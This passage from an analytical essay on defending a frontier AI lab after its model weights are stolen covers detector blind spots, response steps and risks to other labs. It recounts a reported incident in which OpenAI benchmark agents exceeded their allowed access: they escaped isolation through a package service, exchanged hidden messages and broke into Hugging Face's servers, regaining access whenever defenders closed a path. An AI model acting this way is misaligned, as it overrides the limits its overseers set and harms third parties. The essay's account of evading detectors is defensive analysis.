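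Benchmark questions also aren't chosen with a particular model in mind, whereas an intruder chooses what to do. Two detectors might have an *r* of 0.2 across a broad collection of attacks and still both miss the few that a well-prepared intruder would use. Real attacks are also rare compared with harmless events, so a false-alarm rate that looks small on a benchmark could produce more alarms than a security team can investigate. An intrusion usually takes many steps, which gives a detector several chances to catch it, though effectively fewer than the number of steps if it misses them all for the same reason.

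In the closest published work on security, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models decided which software packages involve cryptography. The paper estimated a correlation of 0.52 between their answers, making the five worth about 1.6 independent models. But the correlation includes correct answers, so it doesn't isolate shared errors. Five perfect models would agree completely and make no errors, so the figure probably overstates how much the models fail together.

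*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on analyzing security incidents, which is closer to a detector's work. On questions about how an intruder first got in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-5 67%. If both models answered the same questions, they could have failed together on anywhere from none to 29% of them. Independent errors would give about 10%. No published study seems to have measured *r* between intrusion detectors built on language models, so any value for it is a guess.

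A lab could measure some of this overlap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies related models that write, defend and test software. He proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws made by the model it is checking with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A lab could apply the same comparison to intrusions through a controlled exercise in which its own model plans some simulated break-ins and people or other models plan the rest. If the detector missed 25% of those planned by the lab's model and 10% of the others, the ratio would be 2.5, a clear sign of shared blind spots. A ratio near 1 would mean that planning a break-in with the stolen copy makes it no harder to detect.

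The ratio could even fall below 1. Ghanem cites research showing that models can recognise their own text, so a detector might easily spot its copy's habits. The same research found that models rate their own writing more favourably, which could raise the ratio.

### Would another lab's model be different enough?

Kim's results are discouraging here because switching to another company's model removed so little of the agreement. A study at Airbnb is more encouraging. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Claude models on real flaws from Airbnb's code. In 49 searches of existing code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the known flaws, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%.

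The records of what each model did are more informative than the scores, because they show that each model caught something the other missed. In three cases GPT-5.5 opened the file that contained a well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably caught that kind of flaw. In another case both models noticed the same odd piece of code. Sonnet described it as unconventional, but GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to carry out a privileged operation.

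All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw. Finding some of these required information the models didn't have, such as which data fields Airbnb considers sensitive. Adding another company's model as a second detector wouldn't supply that information, so the lab might gain more by giving it to the detector it already has. The study was small, with one run per model, and GPT-5.5 judged the results, including its own. It also tested code review, where a model has time to examine a file that wasn't written to evade detection.

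Other studies of flaw detection give mixed evidence on whether using different models helps. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that combining models helped more as the code became more complex. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) cites earlier studies in which AI flaw detectors showed fairly low agreement, but those studies also found large differences between runs. To the extent that the disagreement comes from this randomness, running the same model again would help as much as adding a model from another lab.

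Ghanem argues that coming from a different company is weak evidence that a model is independent. Companies train on much of the same public text and code, sometimes start from the same base model and often run their models with similar tools and instructions. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that models distilled from a large model can also inherit its exploitable weaknesses. A lab that watches its network with a small, cheap model distilled from its best one may therefore have fewer independent detectors than it thinks.

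Anthropic's monitors run on older Claude models, so a thief who took only Mythos 5 would have a model related to the monitors but not the monitors themselves. He could learn something from it about how they are likely to err, but he could not test his conclusions on them.

If the detector were built on another lab's closed model, the attacker would not have even a related model to examine. He could study the detector's model only through its developer's service, where his requests would leave a record. This is a better reason to use a competitor's model than any difference in benchmark errors. It does not fully solve the problem, because Ghanem also cites experiments in which inputs designed to fool one model fooled similar models.

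A lab that used a competitor's model through its service would have to send the competitor its security logs. The lab could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the thief could download the same model and study it as easily as the stolen one. An open-weight detector may still catch some attacks that the lab's own model happens to miss.

### Does a good detector need its weights to stay secret?

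Cryptographers would object that a sound defence should survive disclosure of its design. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. By that standard, a detector that fails once an intruder has its weights was badly designed before the theft.

The principle works for ciphers because all the secrecy is in the key, which is short and random. Studying the cipher reveals nothing about the key, and the owner can replace a leaked one in minutes. A learned detector has no equivalent of a key. Its weights are both its design and what an intruder most wants to examine. The lab cannot replace a frontier model in minutes, and if it trains another on similar data by similar methods, many of the old errors will probably return.

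Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good guide to what labs should build, but it gives little reason to trust the detectors they have already built. A lab applying it would assume that the intruder has the model and ask what would still catch him. If nothing would, the lab has been relying on secrecy, even if no one has stolen the model.

A detector still has some value after attackers obtain a copy. Attackers have always been able to buy antivirus software and see what it recognises, and some plainly adapt to it, as the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's September report did. Antivirus software still stops many careless attackers. A detector whose weights have leaked should do the same, but an intruder who can steal a frontier model is unlikely to be careless.

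### What the lab can keep private

The lab can make its detector more like a cipher by moving some of the secrecy into parts it can change. Someone who steals only the weights would still lack several of these parts, and these differ a good deal in how much they help.

The instructions are the easiest part of a detector to replace, and changing them can greatly affect its performance. In tests of flaw detection, *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions usually reduced the models' F1 score, which combines how many flaws they find with how often their reports are correct, to nearly zero. A thief who practises with the wrong instructions may draw the wrong conclusions about what the real detector misses. Unlike a key, though, new instructions need testing before the lab uses them, because they might cripple the detector.

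Instructions are also easier to guess than a key, because there are only so many sensible ways to ask a model whether a log looks suspicious, and a thief can try many of them. At Airbnb, Opus 4.7 gave a verdict on 12 of 40 code changes without opening any files, under instructions that told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. A thief who expected the lab to use similar instructions could learn something useful without knowing the exact wording.

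Keeping the alarm threshold secret helps less. Suppose the detector scores each event from 0 to 100 by how unusual it is and raises an alarm above some threshold. A thief who doesn't know the threshold has to be more careful than one who does. But lowering it from 80 to 60 doesn't change which events score lowest. If an attack scores 5, the lab could catch it only by investigating nearly every event, which no team of human reviewers could do.

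A lab could train its detector further on private logs and simulated intrusions, leaving the thief with only the earlier version. The thief's copy would then be a less reliable guide to what the detector misses, particularly for the kinds of attack the lab had trained on. The two models would still share nearly everything else they had learned, so old blind spots could easily survive in areas the new training didn't touch. The lab can check for this by testing both versions on the same simulated attacks and calculating *r*.

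A separate classifier probably offers more protection than a detector built on the stolen model. If the lab trains a smaller model from scratch on records of its own network, stealing the language model's weights gives the thief neither the classifier nor the records. The thief also cannot rebuild the classifier without knowing what normal activity looks like on that network. But the classifier will have much less general knowledge than a frontier model, and may flag any legitimate work that is unusual. Both the classifier and the language model can also miss an intruder who behaves almost exactly like an employee.

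A deeper intrusion could take all of these too, since even a classifier may be small enough to copy quickly. The lab should store them away from the weights and replace them from time to time, even if nothing seems wrong. It should also keep secret which detectors are running, since a thief can't learn that from the weights and the lab can change it in a day.

### Alarms that use no language model

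Many alarms need no language model. A simple rule can raise one whenever a computer outside a short list reads a file of model weights, or when an account copies far more data than usual. Controls that block an action outright do not depend on the detector's judgment either. Ghanem argues for such tools in checking software, where ordinary programs that test for specific faults do not share a language model's assumptions. He thinks their weakness is that they catch only the faults that someone has written a test for. A rule about unlisted computers likewise misses an intruder who has taken over a listed one.

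Adding an alarm with poor coverage can catch more attacks than adding a second copy of a good detector. Suppose again that the lab's main detector misses 10% of attacks. Adding a copy with an *r* of 0.6 lowers the combined miss rate to 6.4%. Adding an alarm that misses 40% of attacks, but whose misses are independent of the detector's, lowers it to 4%. An independent alarm could miss up to 64% of attacks and still match the copy.

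Assuming that the two detectors' errors are fully independent is optimistic, because quiet attacks are hard for both rules and models to catch. If the crude alarm's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the main detector's, the two together miss about 6.9% of attacks, slightly more than two copies do. The crude alarm is better than a second copy only if the correlation *r* is below about 0.16, so a lab that cares only about accidental misses should measure *r* before choosing between them.

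The choice is much easier if the thief has studied his copy and found a way in that the main detector always misses. A second copy of that detector will most likely miss it too. The crude alarm would still catch him 60% of the time if his method is no better than average at avoiding it, and the stolen weights give him little help in avoiding that alarm. He would get past everything the other 40% of the time, so a lab that fears this kind of thief has good reason to improve its simplest alarms before it adds another language model.

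## What does the developer still hold when both sides run the same model?

Once a thief runs the same model as the lab, neither side has better AI, but the lab still owns the computers that the thief wants to get into. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier research that defenders have the advantage in hacking and nine that attackers do. Defenders design their networks, can monitor them and can add computing resources. An attack also takes time and has to get through every defence. Attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, and need only one success. They also have less bureaucracy and don't have to keep anyone's services running.

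None of these arguments depends on which side has the better model, so they all still apply after a theft. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of them, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, but he calls his judgments about individual arguments preliminary.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents running the same model attacked and defended computer systems. Defending agents patched flaws 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. That lead disappeared when the defenders worked under operational constraints. A lab works under such constraints every day, so the result with constraints is probably the better guide. However, the contests used only one model, from 2025.

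Two of the arguments Lohn collected seem to conflict, since an attacker must get through every defence but needs only one success. The first is about the barriers on a single route into a system, and the second is about the number of routes. Suppose that a lab's network has twenty possible routes in and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past any one barrier. If each route has a single barrier, the chance that at least one route works is

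1 − (1 − 0.3)²⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

If each route has three barriers that fail independently, the attacker has a 2.7% chance on each route (0.3³), and the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ ≈ 42%.

A fourth barrier lowers this to about 15%. With the stolen model, an attacker can easily try all twenty routes, so the lab has to close routes or add barriers that the model cannot get past in the same way.

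*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap attempts favour attackers, who can fail thousands of times and still profit from a few successes. The attacker it describes is a criminal who will take money from anyone. A thief who wants to get back into the same lab has fewer chances, because each failure may alert the lab.

### The attack on Hugging Face

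In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and Hugging Face ended up investigating them with a weaker model.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from agents built on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies for customers to measure the models' full ability.

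No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for answers elsewhere. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another there and exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. Redwood Research, which investigated without payment from OpenAI, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated.

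The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found 14 of its users' credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in the company's systems to run commands on 41 production servers and copy four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level control in several clusters.

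MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the attackers rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to contain test material.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort the company's security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. No single signal was clear. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the path that worked was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face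 has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened, even though the agents were running on its own computers. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July.

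Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, too many to read by hand. They first sent the records to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the blocked requests went to Claude Opus and Fable.

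The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. It helped them rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of days, without sending the logs, which contained the stolen credentials, outside the company.

GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, even though it is clearly weaker than the best closed models. On a log investigation exercise in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), it earned 68% of the points, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91% in one run and 79% in another. But reconstructing an attack is easier than stopping it, and the agents had already been through Hugging Face's systems by the time the company had a timeline of the attack.

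Neither company reported that the agents stole model weights. The agents were looking for test answers, and a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". A spy or an extortionist would behave differently, so one incident of this kind proves little about how a defender would fare against a thief with a stolen model.

OpenAI's own experience is closer to that of a lab facing its stolen weights, because the agents, which were built on its models, also attacked its research network. They gained administrator access to one research cluster even though OpenAI had the source code, the logs, the authority and the computing power.

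### System knowledge and logs

A lab can get more out of the same model than a thief can because it knows its own systems. In *BountyBench* (2025), eight AI agents searched real software for flaws. Without hints, six did no better than an agent that finds nothing. When they were given the type of flaw and the title of a past bug report, all eight had measurable success. Current models need less help than those from early 2025, but a lab can still give its copy far better hints than a thief can, because it has the code, earlier bug reports and a map of which systems connect to which.

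The thief can reduce this advantage by stealing the code, as the agents did at Hugging Face, or by staying in the network long enough to learn how it works. The lab may also know its own systems less well than it thinks, as OpenAI did when it discovered that its package service could be used to reach the internet.

The lab can see in its logs what an intruder tried, including attempts that failed, while the thief sees only how the lab's systems respond to him. The lab loses this advantage if he deletes the records, works where the lab keeps none, or leaves traces that nobody acts on. OpenAI went weeks without acting on such traces. An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network, and the staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to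 stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs.

OpenAI's models also write out their reasoning as they work, and other models can read it for signs of trouble. This record would be much less useful after a theft, because a stolen copy's reasoning would stay on the thief's computers. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests and has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

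### Authority to change or shut down systems

A lab can respond to an intrusion by changing the systems the intruder is using. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents were using to exchange messages. The company also blocked outgoing traffic and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. An intruder with the same model can't stop a lab from making these changes unless he has taken over the controls.

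OpenAI's agents had partly done that by creating the 22 administrator accounts. Incomplete repairs also weakened the company's response. OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had used other flaws to get back on the internet. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

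OpenAI could also end the attack by stopping its own models. By 23 July it reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped and that it had locked down the weights, though it found and shut down one more version six days later. A lab whose weights are on a thief's computers can shut down only its own systems, which may harm its customers more than the thief.

Bureaucracy slows all of this down, which is one of the arguments in Lohn's collection. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to a severe alarm should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

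### More computing power

A frontier lab usually has far more computing power than the thief, so it can run the model more often and for longer. Kassianik and colleagues tested whether that helps more with attack or with investigation. For attack they used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which the model has to retrieve a hidden code. For investigation they used a public exercise from the software company Splunk, in which the model searches logs and answers 31 questions about intrusions at a fictional company. After the runs, they recalculated each score as if the model had failed every task on which it spent more than $0.80:

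| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit | Attack score, full budget | Investigation score, $0.80 limit | Investigation score, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra computing power helps attackers more consistently than defenders, but in percentage points, two models gained more on attack and two gained more on investigation.

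The evidence that a larger budget helps attack more than investigation is a little stronger than it looks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a limit of $0.75 on the attack puzzles, so it had almost no chance to gain from a larger budget. The other three models started from very different scores, and a model that already scores over 90% has little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score the extra money closed. On attack, it closed about 30% of the gap for GPT-5.5, 42% for Opus 4.8 and 43% for V4 Flash. On investigation, it closed 27%, 30% and none, respectively. All three models therefore gained more on attack, though the difference for GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much.

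The investigation test also has a serious weakness, because its questions have been public since 2017 and some models seem to have memorized the answers. Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points without seeing any logs, and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. More computing power doesn't help with answers a model has already memorized, so the test may understate how much it would help in a real investigation.

Kassianik and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A larger budget lets a model explore further and recover from false starts on a hacking puzzle, but in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the model has already overlooked the important evidence. When they doubled V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20, its investigation score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

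If they are right, a lab should spend most of its extra computing power on attacking its own systems, because finding flaws is an attack task even when a defender does it. Using more copies of the model to read the same logs would help less. Zhuo and colleagues recommend something similar, but they would confine the attacking agents to closed, audited practice networks.

The lab's larger budget gives it only a limited advantage. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), more attempts and longer runs made a small open-weight model better at hacking puzzles, but with diminishing returns. A thief with a modest budget therefore gets most of the early gains, and the lab has to spend much more to get further ones. A wealthy state might also match the lab's spending on a few targets.

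### Successor models

A successor model could give the lab back some of the lead it lost in the theft. A lab may have a better model than the ones it sells, though perhaps only slightly better. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model called "Model 2". Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, Axios reports. It also said its most concrete tests no longer register increases in its models' capabilities, so a lab may not know how far ahead of the stolen model its successor is.

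Even a modest successor can help with audits. In the invented program with 1,000 flaws, five audits by the lab left about 24 for the thief's first audit to find. Suppose the successor has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw, a 50% chance for each flaw in the middle group and a 10% chance for each flaw in the old model's blind spot. If the lab then audits the program once with the successor and fixes everything it finds, the thief's first audit should find about 10. The lab would need six more audits with the old model to get the same result. A lab without a successor can therefore make up some of the difference by repeating its audits, but those six would find hardly any of the flaws in the blind spot, and other attackers might exploit those flaws.

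The developer loses the advantage of having a successor model if the thief took that model too, which is a real possibility if the lab stores both in the same place. Safety problems can also make the successor unavailable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved its research model into restricted storage and stopped all use of the model and its derivatives. A lab that mistrusts its newest model might not want to show it every flaw in the company's software, especially just after a break-in.

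### Controls that rest on no model

Some controls work equally well however good the attacker's model is, as long as he can't get around them. The most relevant to weight theft is a limit on outgoing data. The model used earlier as a stand-in for stolen weights is 1.4 terabytes. An intruder could copy it in about four hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 16 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the lab much longer to notice. The lab can still protect the successor model by introducing a limit after the theft, though this can't recover the stolen one.

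Such a limit can fail if it leaves an indirect route open, as OpenAI's did with the package service. The company now enforces limits at two separate levels and is trying to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network rules. It also has software that monitors for unusually large transfers.

A hardware key is a small device that an employee needs to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. Because the secret stays on the device, even a very persuasive fake message cannot get an employee to type it in. But an intruder may not need to log in as a person. The agents at Hugging Face relied largely on credentials that programs use to identify themselves to each other, which hardware keys do not protect. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving programs as few permissions as possible, using credentials that expire quickly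 and monitoring the programs' accounts.

With two-person approval, nobody can copy the weights or change the rules that protect them without a second employee's consent. This stops a single dishonest insider and an intruder who has taken over one account. It doesn't stop two insiders working together, or an intruder who controls the system that records the approvals. It also does little if the second employee approves every request without reading it.

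All these controls run on software, and attackers may use the stolen model to find a flaw in it. A lab should therefore audit the programs that enforce its limits and approvals before its other software, and keep those programs small enough to check thoroughly.

### What to do after a suspected theft

If the intruder may still be inside, the lab should cut off outgoing traffic, as OpenAI did, and replace any credentials the intruder could have copied, before moving on to slower work. Hugging Face revoked its exposed credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

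The lab should start with the flaws it already knows about, because the intruder may have copied the list and because each repair brings a definite gain. AI can do much of this work. The best agent in *BountyBench* patched about 90% of the flaws it received within three tries, far more than any agent could find unaided. The main drawback is that engineers still have to spend time checking the patches and making sure they don't break anything, which delays product work, as it did at Anthropic in April.

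Then the lab should audit its software again with a successor model or, if it has none, with several more runs of the old one. The earlier run on an image library cost about $900, so a single pass over a thousand programs of that size would cost about $900,000. A stronger model might cost more. Checking the results will probably take longer than producing them. In case the intruder is still there, the lab should run the audit and store its results on a separate network, and look for flaws no faster than it can fix them.

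The third task is to replace or supplement detectors that depend on the stolen model, preferably with ones that miss different attacks. Running old and new detectors side by side costs more and creates more false alarms, but switching the old ones off too early could leave some attacks undetected. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own hardware. A lab can run its own model without safety filters, but it should still practise on real attack records and have a second model ready in case it no longer trusts the first.

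Finally, the lab should tighten the controls that don't depend on a model. This work comes last because it takes longest to do properly and the emergency measures should already cover the most urgent part. It can also be the most expensive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of this was due to network security, because OpenAI was also trying to correct its models' behaviour.

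The lab may never take the first step, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents misused its package service for weeks before the company understood what they were doing, and the outage they caused on 4 July did not make it clear. A careful thief who copied the weights and left would be much harder to notice.

A lab that waits for proof may therefore wait for years, but responding to every suspicion would be expensive. If a full response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* after a real theft, it is worth starting when the probability of a theft is higher than *C*/*L*. If the response costs a tenth of the loss, a probability just over 10% is enough. Nobody has a good estimate of *L*, but the lab doesn't need one for the first two tasks, repairing known flaws and auditing the software again. Both also protect it against attackers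 who have stolen nothing, so it can do them without knowing whether a theft has taken place.

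## Does the theft of one lab's weights lower security at the others?

A thief can turn a stolen model on any company, including the labs that compete with the one he robbed. Those labs had no say in the victim's security and may not know that anything has happened, but the theft could harm them in four ways:

- The thief becomes a stronger attacker, whichever lab he goes after next.
- Whatever let him into one lab may let him into others that use the same software, cloud service or vendor.
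- He can use the stolen model to help steal more models.
- He may get hold of discoveries that weaken a defence everyone relies on, such as encryption.

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a frontier model, let alone one that led to a second theft. The evidence for all four is therefore indirect, and some of it consists only of calculations.

### A stronger attacker for every lab

The victim is better placed than its rivals in one respect, because it has probably already used the stolen model to search its own software for flaws and fixed many of those it found. In the invented program with 1,000 flaws, five such audits left about 24 flaws for the thief's first audit to find.

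Suppose that a rival runs a similar program and has also audited it five times, but with a weaker model. That model has a 25% chance of finding each of the 400 easy flaws, a 2% chance for each of the 300 in the middle group, and practically no chance with the last 300. The thief's first audit should then find

400 × 0.75⁵ × 0.5 + 300 × 0.98⁵ × 0.1 + 300 × 0.001 ≈ 75

flaws, three times as many as at the lab he stole from. A rival with an equally good model isn't safe either. If its model has a blind spot that the stolen one lacks, the thief might find about 54. A theft can therefore do more for an attacker's chances against a rival's software than against the victim's. This assumes that he can read the rival's code, which he can do for open-source components but not for private ones unless he steals them too.

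Some rivals may already have used the victim's model to audit their own code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all develop AI models and were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so they could use Mythos Preview this way from the start. Chinese developers could not, and Mosk concludes that the restricted release made software security unequal between firms in different countries.

If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April, the firms that could not legally buy it would have faced an attacker who had it. How much this would have hurt Chinese labs depends on who the thief was. Chinese intelligence would have had little reason to rob them, but a criminal gang might have done so.

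### Software, cloud services and vendors in common

Labs run much of the same open-source software, rent computing power from a few cloud companies and hire some of the same vendors for training data and testing. A flaw in any of these can expose several labs at once, whether or not the attacker has a stolen model.

The best-documented example is the breach at Mercor, which has supplied training services to several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as Quiroz-Gutierrez retells it, the hackers obtained information about Anthropic's past practices that helped the Discord group guess where Mythos Preview was. The group also needed a contractor's access, but the breach shows how one company's lost data can help strangers get into another company's most restricted model. Nobody reported that the group took weights or used the leak against a second lab.

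Shared vendors change the pattern of thefts as well as their number. Suppose that each of three labs has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three lose them is about one in 8,000. Now suppose that half of each lab's risk comes from a vendor they all use, so that a break-in there (a 2.5% chance) exposes all three:

| | Independent risks | Half the risk from a shared vendor |
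|---|---|---|
| At least one lab loses its weights | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| All three do | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| A second lab does, given that the first has | 5% | 51% |

In a given year, a shared vendor makes a theft from at least one of the three labs less likely, because the thefts are concentrated in fewer years. But it makes theft from all three about 200 times as likely.

In the last row, where the labs share a vendor, news of one theft should raise the estimated risk at a second lab from 5% to 51%, even if the thief never runs the stolen model. Two thefts close together would therefore be poor evidence that the first model helped with the second theft, since both labs might just have had the same weak supplier.

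### One theft helping with the next

The stolen model could still help. Suppose that one lab has been robbed and three remain, each with a 5% yearly chance of theft. The chance that at least one of them is robbed within the year is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%.

If the first theft raises each lab's risk to 15%, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ ≈ 39%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a first theft would raise the risk at other labs. The answer is sensitive to that rise:

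| Yearly risk at each remaining lab | Chance of at least one more theft | Expected number of further thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no rise) | 14% | 0.15 |
| 6% | 17% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.30 |
| 15% | 39% | 0.45 |

Tests of hacking ability suggest that the theft would raise the risk to other labs, but they don't show by how much. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to Mosk, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier.

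Those test networks had no active defenders, though. Stealing weights from a frontier lab also involves work the tests leave out, such as moving terabytes of data without setting off an alarm or recruiting an employee. A model that is much better at the simulated attack may be only slightly better at carrying out the whole theft.

The rise would also differ between attackers. A state that could steal the first lab's weights had the necessary skill before it had the model, so 6% might be a better guess for it than 15%. A criminal group with little chance of robbing a lab on its own could gain much more, but only if the thief sold or leaked the model. Who stole the model and what they do with it could therefore matter more to the other labs than how capable the model is.

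### Discoveries that weaken encryption

A lab's model may also produce knowledge that attackers could use, such as a weakness in a widely used method of encryption or digital signing. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and digital signatures let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Labs, their suppliers and nearly everyone else depend on both, so such a weakness could hurt all of them at once.

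On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. It said these discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computers, which could one day break several common encryption methods, together posed a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other government bodies the same day, the NSA said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

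The accompanying guidance tells those operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and sign software. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, which the government had never approved for those networks. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to adopt new methods quickly.

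It is unclear which discoveries the government meant. One possibility is a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had announced two days earlier. Lattice cryptography hides information in mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and several of the new quantum-resistant standards rely on it. The attack would need a quantum computer far better than any that exists. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". However, the NSA referred to companies in the plural, and Matishak and Martin note that its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

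At least one other company seems to know more. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He gave no details. His comment adds only a little to the official warning, because Cloudflare sells internet security and also publicly backed the upgrade.

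A thief could get such a discovery by copying the write-up, which may be a few pages long and much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this possibility, and UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting, says that a rival state with the findings could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. The thief could also steal the model and use it to make the discovery again. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for its latest findings, and a thief who has read the government's warning knows there is something to look for. Repeating the discovery might still take skilled mathematicians and a lot of computing power.

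The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. I think this is less of a concern for a lab's weights than for a foreign ministry's data.

Model weights lose value faster than diplomatic secrets, which can matter for decades. A copy of today's weights decrypted in 2032 would be a six-year-old model. Labs face a more serious danger from an attacker who can read a password as an employee types it, or forge the signature on a software update that several labs install.

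Replacing encryption also takes longer than patching a program. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Labs can probably upgrade their own systems faster, but they have to wait for their suppliers. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the government is bringing AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers together to upgrade before capabilities that threaten encryption reach criminals and hostile states. A theft of model weights could give those groups the capabilities sooner.

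### Why each lab buys too little security

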